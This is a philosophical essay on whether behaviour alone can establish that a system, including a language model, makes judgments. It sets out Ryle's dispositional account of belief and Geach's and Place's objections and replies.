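# Can behaviour alone show that a system makes judgments? The case against the behaviourist analysis of judgment

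## What is a judgment, and what counts as behavioural evidence for one?

Logical behaviourism is the view that statements about the mind mean the same as statements about actual and possible behaviour. Its best-known source is Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949), which treats beliefs as tendencies to act and react in certain ways. Peter Geach attacked that treatment in *Mental Acts* (1957), arguing that a single judgment can show itself in endlessly many kinds of behaviour, depending on what the person wants. Schlosser reports in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable* that philosophers now widely reject the behaviourist theory as untenable. But language models (the programs behind chatbots) have revived the question of whether behaviour alone can show that a system makes judgments. They produce text that reads as if its writer had come to conclusions, and people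 disagree about whether anything in them does so.

### Judging, believing, asserting, understanding

Suppose that Ruth sees dark cloud in the west and concludes that it will rain. Her concluding is a judgment, the act of taking something to be so at a particular time. The logician Gottlob Frege defined judgment as the acknowledgment of the truth of a thought, a formula that Johnston (2021) finds throughout Frege's work from 1891 on. Frege used "thought" to mean the content that a sentence expresses, which a person can have in mind without accepting. If Ruth was wondering a minute earlier whether it would rain, she had the same content in mind but had not yet judged it to be true. Similarly, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, someone who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" utters the words "it is raining" without claiming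 that it is.

In the collection *Judgment*, Ball quotes Geach's remark that acts of judgment are "plainly episodic", meaning that they have a place in a series of events. We can ask whether Ruth made her judgment before or after she heard the forecast. Her judgment settled a question about the weather, which is separate from the question of what to do about it. Calling the judgment an act also doesn't imply that she chose her conclusion. Ball takes a mental act to be, roughly, the exercise of some mental capacity, and he leaves open whether judging is voluntary. Nobody can look at a clear sky and simply decide to conclude that it will rain, the way one can decide to raise a hand.

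By nine Ruth is on the telephone about something else and is no longer thinking about the weather, but she still believes that it will rain. Belief is the lasting state of taking something to be so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) stresses that it needs no active reflection, since an adult can have only a few of their beliefs in mind at once. The philosopher H. H. Price argued in the Gifford Lectures' *The Dispositional Analysis* that if believing something required having it in mind, we would lose most of our beliefs every night when we fell asleep. The state need not last long, though. Price's motorist on a hot afternoon believes for a second or two that there is water on the road ahead, then realises that it is a mirage.

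Philosophers often call both things beliefs and distinguish them with an adjective. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a belief at the front of the mind is "occurrent" and one in the background is "standing". Ruth's judgment may start a belief or reaffirm one she already had, as when she looks out again at ten and thinks, "yes, rain". Ball therefore considers the proposal that a judgment is the activation of a belief, whether or not the belief is new.

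Schwitzgebel (2008) argues in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* that a person's judgment can also differ from their belief. His example is a person who sincerely avows that the races are intellectually equal but often acts and reacts as if they were not. On his view, this person judges that the races are equal when the question comes up, but their belief is somewhere between believing it and not believing it. If he is right, evidence about how someone generally behaves bears on what they believe, but a further step is needed to show what they judged on a particular occasion.

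Assertion is the public act of claiming that something is the case. Ruth asserts that it will rain when she tells her brother so. Frege held that an assertion is the outward sign of a judgment, but people can produce the sign without the judgment, as they do when they lie. Marsili's *Lying and Insincerity* gives the usual definition of a lie as an explicit assertion of something the speaker believes to be false. Ruth may believe that it will rain but tell her brother that it will stay dry because she wants him to come on a picnic. She may also judge that it will rain and not assert it.

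An "expression" of a judgment is any behaviour that shows the judgment, in words or in action, so Ruth expresses hers by bringing in the washing as much as by speaking. Not every assertion is an expression in this sense, because when Ruth lies to her brother that it will stay dry, she asserts something she hasn't judged to be true.

Understanding is also distinct from judgment. To judge that it will rain, Ruth has to grasp what it would be for it to rain, but someone can grasp that and have no opinion about today. Price gives an example of people acting without the relevant concept. For centuries people ate fruit and so acted as if a diet rich in vitamins were good for the health, but they could not have believed it, because nobody yet had the concept of a vitamin. People can also say things before they fully understand them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Daniel Dennett's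 example of a child who learns to say "Daddy is a doctor" long before having an adult understanding of the fact, and for whom there may be no precise moment at which the belief arrives. In its relation to time, understanding resembles belief more than judgment. Place (1999), in *Ryle's Behaviorism*, cites Ludwig Wittgenstein's observation that we can say "Since yesterday I have understood this word" but not that we have been understanding it continuously since then.

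Writing about AI often uses "judgment" in another sense, which should be set aside here. Brian Cantwell Smith contrasts judgment with "reckoning", the manipulation of representations, which he thinks is all that AI systems have done so far. In Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, he uses "judgment" to mean a seasoned ability to deliberate with an open mind, the quality we praise as "good judgment", and he thinks it requires caring about the truth. This demands much more than judgment in Geach's sense. Someone who concludes that it will rain because a horoscope promised a wet week has made a judgment in Geach's sense, even though they have shown poor judgment in Smith's.

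### Dispositions, and two kinds of behaviourism

The behaviourist account of the mind rests on the idea of a disposition, a readiness to do something if certain conditions arise. Brittle glass would break if struck, and it is brittle even when nothing is striking it. Price analyses a statement about a disposition as a series of conditional statements. To call a rubber band elastic is to say that it would return to about its old length if stretched and released, to about its old shape if bent, and so on. Dispositions can be brief. Sealing wax, for example, is sticky only while it is in the candle flame and for perhaps ten seconds afterwards.

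Most philosophers now think this translation into conditionals is too simple. Schlosser gives one of the standard counterexamples, in which a sorcerer stands ready to put a protective coating on a fragile glass the moment anyone strikes it. The glass would not break if struck, yet it seems fragile all along. So when something interferes, what a thing would do can differ from what it is disposed to do.

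Belief brings dispositions with it, as almost everyone agrees. If Ruth believes that it will rain, she is disposed to agree when someone predicts rain, to be surprised if the day stays dry, and to plan on rain. The dispute is over whether her belief consists in these dispositions or whether they are only its outward sign.

"Behaviourism" is the name of more than one doctrine. The best known is a view about how to do psychology, and it is not the one that matters for judgment. John Watson wanted psychologists to study behaviour and leave out private mental states, and B. F. Skinner tried to explain what animals and people do by their surroundings and past rewards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* describes a typical experiment, in which a hungry rat is put in a chamber where pressing a lever while a light is on brings food. The rat then presses the lever more often,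 and the psychologist explains the change without mentioning what the rat thinks.

Logical behaviourism is a thesis about meaning. It holds that when we say Ruth believes it will rain, we are describing what she might do in various situations, not a state hidden inside her. Part of its appeal came from logical positivism, which held that the meaning of a scientific statement lies in the observations that would verify it. We verify statements about other people's minds by observing their behaviour, so those statements seemed to be about behaviour. Another attraction was that if believing is a set of bodily tendencies, it doesn't require an immaterial soul. Schlosser separates the view into a claim about what mental words mean and a claim about what mental states are, where the first is meant to establish the second.

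Ullin Place used the American spelling "behaviorism" for the psychologists' research programme and the British spelling "behaviourism" for the philosophical view of language he attributed to Ryle and Wittgenstein, though whether Wittgenstein held it is disputed. Neither doctrine requires the other. A psychologist can record only lever presses and still suppose that the word "belief" names an inner state. Ryle, on Place's reading, took no position on what psychologists ought to study.

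### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, that its developers have trained to continue text. The network takes a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that might come next. After "There is black cloud in the west, so it will probably", a well-trained model gives "rain" a high probability. A program then picks one token, usually partly at random, adds it to the string and runs the network again, until the output is complete. Developers train the network on huge amounts of existing text, gradually adjusting its numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. They usually train it further, for instance on sample conversations and people's ratings of its answers, so that it responds as an assistant would. Many models also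 write out intermediate steps before an answer and send commands to other software, so their behaviour includes searching the web or editing files as well as talking.

When such a model prints "It will rain this afternoon", the output has the form of an assertion. The dispute is about whether it expresses a judgment.

### How much behaviour?

"Behavioural evidence" can mean very different amounts of evidence. The smallest is the record, which is what a person or system has actually said and done. Ruth's record for the morning might be that she muttered "looks like rain" and took an umbrella off its hook. A language model's record would be a set of transcripts. Any record is finite and fits more than one explanation. For example, Ruth may have taken the umbrella to return it to a neighbour.

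The full profile is much larger. It comprises everything the system would say and do in any situation, including situations that never arise. Ruth's profile includes what she would answer if asked, whether she would bet on a dry afternoon, and what she would do if the cloud blew over. Nobody can observe a full profile, so Price calls statements about a person's beliefs inductive hypotheses, which extend from cases we have seen to cases we have not. Testers can collect a far bigger sample from a language model than from a person, though it is still only a sample. They can put the same question to the same model a thousand times, varying a word each time, whereas Ruth would remember being asked before. Because the model picks tokens partly by chance, each version of the question usually has a spread of probable outputs rather than a single fixed one.

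The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on belief uses an imaginary alien, Rudolfo, to explore what the full behavioural profile might settle. Rudolfo steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. His behavioural dispositions are entirely normal by human standards, but we know almost nothing about what is inside his head. Many people find it natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, while others will want to know what is inside his head before they agree.

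The third grade adds facts about what the system wants, or about how it came to behave as it does, to the record or the profile. Someone who expects rain will take an umbrella only if she thinks it will keep the water off and does not want to get wet, so Ruth's umbrella is much better evidence that she expects rain once we know that she hates getting wet. History may also matter. Some philosophers hold that what an inner state represents depends partly on how evolution or learning produced it. If so, two creatures could now be disposed to behave in all the same ways and still believe different things.

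In the strict sense, behavioural evidence includes nothing beyond the full profile. It excludes a system's wants, which are themselves mental, and its history of learning, which concerns where the behaviour came from. An argument that relies on either may be good, but it isn't an argument from behaviour alone.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse

Critics of behaviourism may be making either of two claims. The irreducibility claim is that we cannot say what it is to make a given judgment by describing behaviour in non-mental terms. The evidence claim is that behaviour alone cannot establish that a system made a judgment. Geach's objection to Ryle supports the irreducibility claim, but the evidence claim does not follow from the irreducibility claim.

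A sign can be good evidence of a condition without being that condition. A fever is a raised body temperature, while an infection is the invasion of the body by microbes. Some infections cause no fever, and some fevers come from a drug reaction or an autoimmune disease. Even so, a temperature of 39.5 degrees in a child gives a doctor good evidence of an infection. Doctors treat a particular kind of small white spot on the inside of the cheek as even stronger, almost conclusive evidence of measles, but they don't take the spots to be the disease itself.

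The comparison is limited because doctors learned how reliably fevers indicate infection partly by finding the microbes in blood samples and under microscopes, and it is much less clear how one could check for judgments in a similar way. So the medical case leaves open whether behaviour is good evidence of judgment. It shows only that the difference between behaviour and judgment doesn't settle the question.

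Behaviourists have tended to make the opposite mistake, treating the evidence for a belief as the belief itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on behaviourism lists, among the reasons for holding the view, that we attribute beliefs to others on the basis of what they do. It describes the step from there to the idea that believing consists in what they do as short and in some ways appealing. The starting point is hard to dispute. If Ruth would behave the same way whether she believed it was raining or believed it was not, an observer would have no grounds for attributing either belief to her. But this shows only that behaviour is evidence for belief, in the way that symptoms are evidence for a disease, and not that belief consists in behaviour.

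The evidence claim is stronger the more behaviour it covers. A behaviourist could accept it about the record, since a morning's behaviour shows only a fragment of anyone's dispositions. Applied to the full profile, the claim means that no amount of testing would ever be enough, and a behaviourist has to reject it. If "Ruth judged that it would rain" simply meant something about her profile, then anyone who knew the whole profile and understood the words would know whether she had judged. This strong form of the evidence claim therefore implies the irreducibility claim, but not the other way round. A critic who has refuted Ryle still needs another argument to show that a machine's behaviour could never prove that it judges.

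## How did Ryle explain belief and judgment through behaviour?

The Oxford philosopher Ryle opposed a picture of the mind that he traced chiefly to Descartes. In this picture, each person has a bodily history that anyone can observe and a mental history that only that person can observe. On this view, someone who says that Ruth believes it will rain is reporting something in her private history, and her remarks and her umbrella are at best clues to it. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) called this picture "the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine" and admitted that he meant the name to be abusive.

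Ryle's main objection concerns our knowledge of other people. If "believes" named a hidden mental episode, no teacher, friend or biographer could ever check whether they had used the word correctly. Yet people apply such words to each other all day, mostly get them right, and correct themselves when they don't. Philosophers have a concept of belief to puzzle over only because this practice works, so a theory that would make it impossible must be wrong.

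Ryle also thought that the picture leads to a regress. Suppose a chess move is clever only because clever planning came before it. Planning can also be done cleverly or stupidly, so clever planning would need more clever planning before it, and so on for ever. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* explains, some intelligent acts must therefore be intelligent without any earlier act of theorising. People may still plan in their heads, but hidden planning can't be what makes every intelligent act intelligent.

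On Ryle's view, the difference lies in what else the person can and would do. He imagines a drunkard who makes the one chess move that wrecks his opponent's plan. Without finding out what went through his head, the spectators attribute the move to luck if most of his other moves break the rules, he couldn't explain the move, and he probably wouldn't repeat it in the same position.

### Dispositions with many manifestations

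Ryle treats "believe" as a word for a disposition. The simplest dispositions, which he calls "single-track", show themselves in nearly the same way every time, as a smoker's habit does in smoking. Others show themselves in many ways. A hard object resists being squashed, but it also makes a sharp sound when struck, hurts you if you bump into it, and makes a ball bounce off. Ryle says that Jane Austen had to show her heroine's particular kind of pride in a thousand different situations, because no single reaction could have represented it. He counts belief among these many-track dispositions.

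According to Ryle, someone who believes that the ice on a pond is dangerously thin will say so without hesitation, object when others deny it, and draw conclusions from it. They will also skate warily, shudder, imagine accidents and warn other skaters. A shudder has little in common with a warning, but Ryle says all these responses belong together because the phrase "thin ice" would come into the description of each. That seems right. But if only the content of the belief unites the responses, someone who didn't already understand what it is to believe that the ice is thin couldn't tell which responses belong on the list. Ryle doesn't dwell on this consequence.

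For Ryle, a person's own words don't settle what he believes. A skater may insist, even to himself, that the ice will hold, but he shows that he has doubts if he keeps to the edge and calls his children away from the middle. Ryle uses this example against philosophers who suppose that a man who believes the earth is round must from time to time perform a special inner act of judging that it is. Ryle says that even if we knew the man performed this act, we wouldn't accept that he believed the earth was round unless he also inferred, imagined, said and did many other things that fitted the belief.

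### The gardener who expects rain

Ryle's best-known example is a gardener who expects rain all afternoon. He leaves the watering can in the tool-shed, keeps his coat handy, plants out more seedlings, "and so on", but he need not keep telling himself that rain is coming.

Ryle denies that the gardener must be thinking about rain the whole time to have a reason to keep his coat nearby. The gardener tells himself that it will rain only at certain moments, but he obviously still expects rain in between, so his expectation can't consist of these forecasts. He makes them because he expects rain, and he keeps his coat handy for the same reason.

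This argument is persuasive about belief but much less informative about judgment, because Ryle introduces the gardener only after separating two uses of "expect". In the first, a person considers at a particular moment whether something will happen and accepts that it will, and it makes sense to ask exactly when they did so. Ruth does very nearly this when she looks at the cloud and concludes that it will rain, and Ryle doesn't deny that people do it. The gardener illustrates the second use, in which to expect rain is to be ready for it. The list of gardening behaviour explains this readiness, not the act of accepting at a particular moment that it will rain.

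The list also depends on what the gardener wants, and Geach would attack it on this point. Ryle comes close to noticing the problem. He says that a person who knows the ice is thin, and also cares about it, will tend to act in the ways he has listed, but he doesn't mention caring when he describes the person who believes it.

### Licences to infer

Ryle argues that the function of a sentence like "the gardener expects rain" is not to report anything, including a hidden episode. He starts with scientific laws. A bacteriologist who discovers a law connecting a disease with a kind of bacterium can infer the bacterium from the disease, explain the disease, and perhaps prevent it. She hasn't discovered a third thing, an invisible bond between the two. Ryle calls the law an "inference-ticket" because it permits its holder to move from one statement of fact to another, as a season ticket permits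 its holder to travel.

Statements about dispositions work in a similar way, except that they apply to a particular thing or person. If you know that John Doe knows French and learn that he has read a telegram in French, you are entitled to infer that he understood it. The statement that he knows French allows exceptions, so nobody withdraws it because he failed to respond when he was drunk, asleep or in a panic, or because he couldn't understand a highly technical treatise.

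Ryle expected readers to object that such a statement could be true only if something were going on in John Doe now. He replied that we often know that a wire conducts electricity without having discovered any hidden process in it. If we did postulate one, he said, its only theoretical use would be to entitle us to predictions and explanations that we already make.

Place rejects part of this. Ryle held that the brittleness of a pane of glass is not a cause of its breaking, because he assumed that only events can be causes. Place replies that if the glass had been less brittle, the stone would not have broken it, and that this is enough to make the brittleness one of the causes. He thinks that to talk of licences is to confuse the truth of what we say about the glass with the existence of a property in the glass. Place seems to be right, because a licence entitles someone to predict that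 the glass will break but does not help to break it. If beliefs are dispositions, then they may also be among the causes of what people do, which Ryle was anxious to deny.

### Acts that happen at a time

Dispositions alone don't cover everything we say about minds. When we say a motorist is driving carefully, "carefully" seems to describe something happening now. Yet Ryle doesn't want to say that the motorist is doing two things, driving and performing a hidden act of taking care.

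To explain this, Ryle compares two statements about a bird. "It is flying south" describes what the bird is doing. "It is migrating" describes the same flight but also implies what else the bird would do, such as continue towards Africa, so it can be wrong in more ways. Ryle calls such statements "semi-hypothetical" because they combine a report of an event with a conditional claim. The careful motorist is likewise driving in a state of readiness. He hasn't foreseen a runaway donkey, but he would cope if one appeared.

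Ryle treats meaningful speech in the same way. He holds that to say something purposely and attentively, aloud or in one's head, is to think the thought. Someone who says "tomorrow cannot be Sunday, unless today is Saturday", and means it, doesn't also have a separate thought that gives the sentence its sense. When philosophers try to describe the separate thought, he observes, they describe the same sentence again, spoken silently, and the meaning of that silent sentence would need explaining too.

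Place objected to this account in 1954, arguing that paying attention is not the same as being ready to do well. A beginner can concentrate hard on a skill he hasn't learned and still fail, and an expert who attends to his arm muscles instead of the approaching ball will miss it. Place concluded that attending is an internal activity, probably a brain process, but he kept Ryle's analysis for belief and knowledge. If he is right about attention, Ryle's method fails for at least one thing that people do at particular times, and judging also happens at particular times.

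### Why Ryle distrusted the word "judgment"

Ryle discusses judgment directly in his chapter on the intellect, beginning with some mocking questions. He asks how many acts of judging John Doe performed before breakfast, whether they were tiring, and whether the breakfast bell stopped him halfway between his premisses and his conclusion. John Doe can answer such questions about the ordinary incidents of his morning, but he has no idea how to answer them about his judgments.

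Ryle argues that words such as "judgment" and "inference" are properly used to classify the parts of a finished piece of reasoning. For example, we can call the conclusions in a historian's lecture or a detective's report judgments. He thinks it is a mistake to suppose that each part must have been caused by a counterpart in the thinker's head. He compares this to confusing building a path with walking on it. A farmer digs, carts gravel and rolls the ground, then strolls along the path when it is ready. Looking for acts of judging in the middle of an investigation is like looking for strolling while the farmer is still building the path.

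In Ryle's example, a detective works out that the gamekeeper killed the squire. During the inquiry he tries out suggestions, questions himself and follows clues that lead nowhere. Ryle says that if we must use the "odd expression" of making a judgment, the detective makes it when he states this part of his theory to himself, to reporters or to Scotland Yard. He makes it again every time he repeats the statement. He did not also make it in a separate act earlier, during the investigation.

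Ryle accepts that someone can come to a conclusion at a particular time. He allows that the detective may say to himself on Wednesday, for the first time, that it was the gamekeeper, but also that the case against the gamekeeper may strengthen so gradually that there is no such moment. He denies that reaching a conclusion is an activity that takes time. He groups "conclude" with "arrive" and "checkmate" as "got it" verbs. Similarly, we can ask how long it took someone to run a race but not how long it took to win it.

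The questions about breakfast therefore establish less than Ryle's tone suggests. They count against the idea that judging is a process one could dawdle over, but it could still be an event that happens at a definite moment. Winning a race is such an event, although it isn't a further stretch of running. Ruth's conclusion about the rain could be an event of the same kind.

But the comparison with winning doesn't quite fit judgment either. Ruth can conclude that it will rain and be wrong, but nobody can win a race they lost. Place points out that Ryle's class of achievement words, which includes the "got it" verbs, conflates naming an instantaneous event with implying success. He gives "decide" as a verb that does only the first. "Judge", in the sense that matters here, looks like another, and Ryle has no account designed for it.

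### What Ryle conceded

Ryle never claimed that all mental words stand for dispositions. Place lists the private occurrences that Ryle accepted: bodily sensations such as throbs and tingles, mental images, tunes running through one's head, silent reading, mental arithmetic and some kinds of pondering. Place thinks that Ryle found this concession embarrassing and did his best to play it down.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that private episodes are not a problem for Ryle, since the privacy of some episodes doesn't make all of mental life private. That is a fair defence, because Ryle was attacking the view that mental words always refer to hidden episodes. He also held that silent and spoken reasoning exercise the same abilities and must meet the same standards. Privacy matters in practice, because an examiner can't give marks for work that a candidate keeps in his head, but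 Ryle thought it made no difference in theory.

It makes some difference for judgment, though. Ruth might say "rain" to herself, mean it, and give no sign of it before the telephone rings. An observer with a complete record of her visible behaviour would miss the event. Ryle could reply that she would have told anyone who asked, so the judgment would appear in her full profile of possible behaviour. But the fact that she would have told someone is different from the fact that she silently said something, and Ryle accepts both kinds of fact.

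Ryle was nevertheless confident that behaviour can tell us what people think. He admits that any single action might be a pretence, but says it doesn't follow that all of them might be. Someone who fakes remorse imitates people who really feel it, so neither he nor his victims could understand the pretence unless people could usually recognise real remorse. We also know what further evidence would expose a hypocrite. If he professes devotion to a cause, we would like to see what he does when he hears that it needs half his fortune. This is a good reply to someone who doubts all behaviour at once, but it doesn't guarantee that we can get the decisive test in a given case, and Ryle says that often we can't.

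### Was Ryle a behaviourist?

Towards the end of the book, Ryle predicts that readers will "harmlessly" stigmatise its general trend as behaviourist. He then criticises the early behaviourist psychologists for not deciding whether thinking just consists in complicated noises and movements, or goes on behind them and is merely unsuitable for laboratory study. He thinks both views are mistaken.

Place counts Ryle as a behaviourist about language, and says that Ryle, unlike Wittgenstein, accepted the label. The argument starts from two assumptions that Place says philosophers took for granted at the time: that language exists mainly to let people inform each other about a world they share, and that children learn its basic words when someone shows them examples. Nobody can show a child an example of someone else's private experience, so psychological words must mainly describe and explain what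 other people visibly say and do.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, Ryle held none of the main doctrines now called behaviourism. The entry argues that he did not translate each mental statement into a set of conditionals about behaviour, though he is usually read that way. His list of what would support the statement that Jones believes the earth is round has no end, and it includes imagining, which Jones can do while sitting still. On this reading, Ryle was reminding us how we settle disputes about what people believe rather than defining belief.

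The two sides are partly talking about different doctrines. Place's version concerns what psychological words are mainly for, and one can accept it without thinking that those words could be translated into descriptions of movement. On translation, Ryle's text supports the encyclopedia entry. His lists are full of words like "warily", and a camera doesn't record wariness as it records speed. But the entry makes him sound more cautious than he often was. He writes that to believe the ice is thin *is* to be prone to do and feel the things he lists, which can reasonably be read as a statement of what belief consists in. The text therefore supports calling him a behaviourist if that means someone who thinks belief is nothing more than a set of tendencies, which may include tendencies to have feelings and silent thoughts, but not the claim that he reduced belief to behaviour described in non-mental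 terms.

### The wink and the twitch

Ryle came to think that the book had said too little about thinking that doesn't show in behaviour, like that of the figure in Rodin's statue *Le Penseur* ("The Thinker"). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he returned to the problem in his later essays, hoping to avoid the errors of both Descartes and the behaviourists.

In the most famous example from these essays, one boy's eyelid twitches and another boy winks at a friend as a signal. The movements may be exactly alike, but only the second boy has done something that his friend could understand or misunderstand. Ryle had already mentioned this difference in 1949, when he insisted that we can keep it without believing in a second, ghostly world. In the later work he called a description of the bare movement "thin" and one that includes what the person is trying to do "thick".

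A thick description doesn't add a second action. In another of Ryle's examples, a statesman who ends a war by signing a treaty does far more than write the seven letters of his surname, but he isn't doing one thing with his pen and another in his mind. Similarly, *Le Penseur* may be doing nothing except muttering geometrical phrases to himself, but he is muttering them to find out whether they lead to a proof. According to the encyclopedia, neither "muttering" nor "muttering and something else as well" captures the purpose that makes this an experiment.

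If behaviour means bodily movement, these examples rule out a purely behavioural reading of Ryle, because the same movement can belong to different acts. A behaviourist can still appeal to what each boy would do next. The winker would probably try again if his friend were looking the other way, and the boy with the twitch would not. But the winker would try again only if he still wanted to send the signal, and he might well stop if he thought the teacher had seen him.

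## Why did Geach hold that a judgment is not a pattern of behaviour?

Geach thought that all behaviour depends on what the agent wants, as the boy's second wink does, and this point is central to his case against treating beliefs as dispositions to behave. In *Mental Acts*, he first makes two more general objections to Ryle's use of dispositions.

Geach (1916–2013) was above all a logician. He attended Wittgenstein's lectures in Cambridge after the war, though Kenny (2015) judges in *Peter Thomas Geach* that Frege influenced him more. Kenny describes *Mental Acts* as an attack on both behaviourism and "abstractionism", the theory that we acquire a concept by attending to some feature of our experience and ignoring the rest.

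Geach uses "mental act" for what a storyteller reports when describing what people thought, felt, saw or heard, as opposed to what they openly said and did. For example, St Peter performed two mental acts when he heard the cock crow and remembered Christ's prophecy. Geach thought nobody seriously disputes that such acts happen. He took his disagreement with Ryle to be about what reports of them mean, because he read Ryle as holding that they are really conditional, or partly conditional, statements about outward behaviour. Place objects that this reading overlooks the private episodes Ryle accepted. But Ryle did treat "believe" as a word for a disposition, so Geach's objections still apply to his account of belief.

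### Opium and magnets

In Molière's play *Le Malade imaginaire*, a doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power". The joke is that this explains nothing, since a dormitive power is just a power to put people to sleep. Geach compares this with Ryle's explanation that a glass broke because it was brittle. If brittleness is only a tendency to break, the explanation seems equally empty. Likewise, if expecting rain is only a tendency to do things like keeping a coat handy, it would be empty to say that the gardener keeps his coat handy because he expects rain.

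Place replies that Geach has confused two requests for explanation. If someone asks why a particular glass broke when a stone hit it, "because it was brittle" is a proper answer, since a less brittle glass would have survived. The same answer is useless if someone asks why glass in general is brittle. Molière's doctor is absurd because he is answering a question about opium in general. If he had been explaining why one patient dozed off after taking some, the drug's tendency to put people to sleep would have been a sufficient explanation.

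Place seems right that "Ruth took the umbrella because she expected rain" is informative even if expecting rain is a tendency, because she might instead have taken it to return it to a neighbour.

Geach's comparison with magnets is harder to answer. He imagines someone asking a physicist why he bothers to look for an actual difference between magnetised and unmagnetised iron, instead of just saying that if we do certain things to the iron, certain results will follow. The physicist would be impatient, and more so if he heard that his research rested on the logical mistake of taking "this is magnetised" for a plain statement about the iron. Physicists did find a difference. Iron contains tiny regions that each act as a magnet, and in a magnetised piece more of them point the same way.

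Place answers that Ryle was explaining what statements about dispositions mean, and that he left it to scientists to find out what makes them true. That is a fair defence of the analysis, since sailors understood the word "magnetised" long before anyone knew about magnetic regions. But Place also reports that, according to the philosopher C. B. Martin, Ryle went further in a 1953 conversation and agreed with Price that some mental dispositions might be "ultimate", with nothing underlying them. Geach scorned this idea and declined to argue the point. He said that a person might likewise hold that scientists have no more reason to expect an existing difference behind every difference in behaviour than a gambler has to trust his system, and that their success so far has been luck.

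The magnet example gives us good reason to think that if Ruth is ready for rain and her brother isn't, there is already some difference between them, but it doesn't show that "Ruth expects rain" is a statement about that difference. A behaviourist who makes a claim only about the meaning of "expects" can agree that something in Ruth's brain explains her readiness, just as something in the iron explains why it attracts nails.

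### The logic of "would have"

Ryle's analysis relies on sentences about what a person would do in situations that may never arise. Geach objected that the logic of such sentences was "a very ill-explored territory", and he thought it a scandal that philosophers counted it as progress to rewrite plain statements in this form. He made the same objection to phenomenalists, who explained statements about physical objects in terms of the experiences people would have under various conditions.

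In elementary logic, "if p, then q" counts as true whenever p is false. Suppose that nobody ever strikes a certain glass. Then "if someone strikes the glass, it will break" is true, and so is "if someone strikes the glass, it will not break". The same holds for a lump of rubber that nobody strikes. So the "if" in Ryle's analysis has to mean something else, and in 1957 there was no adequate formal theory of that other meaning.

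Place wrote in 1999 that the logic of these conditionals was still "no nearer to solution". He defended Ryle by appealing to a gut feeling that something becomes clear when we hear that a brittle glass is one that would have shattered if dropped. He thought the trouble came from treating the conditional as a link between the truth of two statements rather than between two situations.

Place was out of date about the logic of conditionals. Robert Stalnaker in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973 had published theories that most philosophers now take as their starting point. Roughly, a conditional is true if the "then" part holds in all the possible situations where the "if" part is true and which otherwise differ as little as possible from how things actually are. Logicians have since worked out precisely which inferences this allows. For example, we can't freely add conditions to the "if" part. If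 Ruth heard thunder, she would run out and bring in the washing, but it doesn't follow that she would do so if she heard thunder and the washing was already indoors.

So Geach's complaint no longer holds in the form he gave it, because a behaviourist can now use conditionals with a respectable logic. But the logic doesn't determine which possible situations differ least from the actual one, and philosophers still argue about that. It also doesn't solve the problem of the fragile glass that a sorcerer is ready to protect.

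The newer theories support Geach in one way. On Lewis's version, what would have happened depends on how things actually are, including the laws of nature. If two pieces of iron in the same surroundings were alike in every actual respect, it could not be true of only one of them that it would attract a nail. So a difference in what would happen requires some actual difference, as Geach's physicist assumes.

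Geach also made fun of Ryle's idea that a statement about a disposition is a licence to make inferences. On that view, he said, to report that some rubber has begun to lose its elasticity is to report that such a licence is about to expire, when obviously the rubber has changed. Place, who defends much of Ryle's account, concedes this point. The point applies equally to belief. If Ruth hears a better forecast and stops expecting rain, the change is in Ruth, whatever other people are entitled to infer about her.

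### The corrupt gardener and Dr Johnson

Suppose that Ryle's gardener, who leaves his watering can in the shed, is a discontented or corrupt servant who wants the garden ruined. Leaving the can there no longer suggests that he expects rain. If anything, it suggests that he expects a dry afternoon and hopes the seedlings will die. Geach says that Ryle smuggled in the information we need just by calling the man a gardener, because we then assume that he wants the plants to grow.

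His other example comes from the life of the eighteenth-century writer Samuel Johnson. As a young man, Johnson had refused out of pride to go with his father to the market at Uttoxeter. Many years later he stood there bareheaded in the rain as a penance. Geach supposes that he may have arrived before the rain and waited for it without his hat. If so, Johnson was acting on his expectation of rain just as much as someone who opens an umbrella. But nobody could have recognised this without knowing that he wished to do penance.

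These examples show that there is no action a person will tend to perform just because they expect rain. Johnson takes his hat off, Ruth puts hers on, and a farmer with a dry field may do nothing except smile. A behaviourist could reply that people who expect rain *usually* take cover, since most people want to stay dry. That rule is useful for guessing what strangers think, but it can't be what "expects rain" means, because the phrase means the same when applied to Johnson as to anyone else.

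Even a spoken answer shows what a person believes only if he wants to answer truthfully. Johnson and Ruth would both presumably say "yes" if asked whether it was going to rain, but the corrupt gardener may have good reason to tell his employer that the day will be fine. A behaviourist who mentions the wish to be truthful has used another mental term, which must also be explained through behaviour.

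However, the people in Geach's examples who believe different things would also behave differently in some situations. Suppose an acquaintance told both Johnson and a man standing bareheaded in the same spot because he expects sunshine that the clouds were about to blow over. Johnson would be disappointed and the other man would not. So the examples show that we can't infer a belief from any one action or list of typical actions. They leave open whether someone who knew everything a person would do could work out what that person believed.

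### The argument from variety

Geach's examples can be combined with Ryle's own observation that belief shows itself in many unlike ways. The result is a general argument against explaining a judgment as a pattern of behaviour:

1. A single judgment can show itself in indefinitely many kinds of behaviour.
2. These kinds of behaviour have nothing in common that we can describe without using mental terms.
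3. An analysis of the judgment as behaviour, in non-mental terms, must say what they have in common.
4. So there is no such analysis.

Ryle would accept that one judgment has indefinitely many expressions, since he leaves his own lists open. If Ruth concludes that it will rain, she might put a bucket under the hole in the roof, leave the car unwashed, or bet against a cricket match finishing on time. Nobody could list every such action in advance, because each new purpose she might have would add to the list.

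The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that nothing non-mental unites these kinds of behaviour. They don't look alike, since fetching a bucket is a different movement from placing a bet. Their results also differ, since Ruth's umbrella keeps her dry and Johnson gets soaked. An outward cause such as a dark cloud doesn't unite them either, because Ruth could have reached the same conclusion from a forecast or a falling barometer, and the same cloud might lead a photographer to fetch his camera without any thought of rain.

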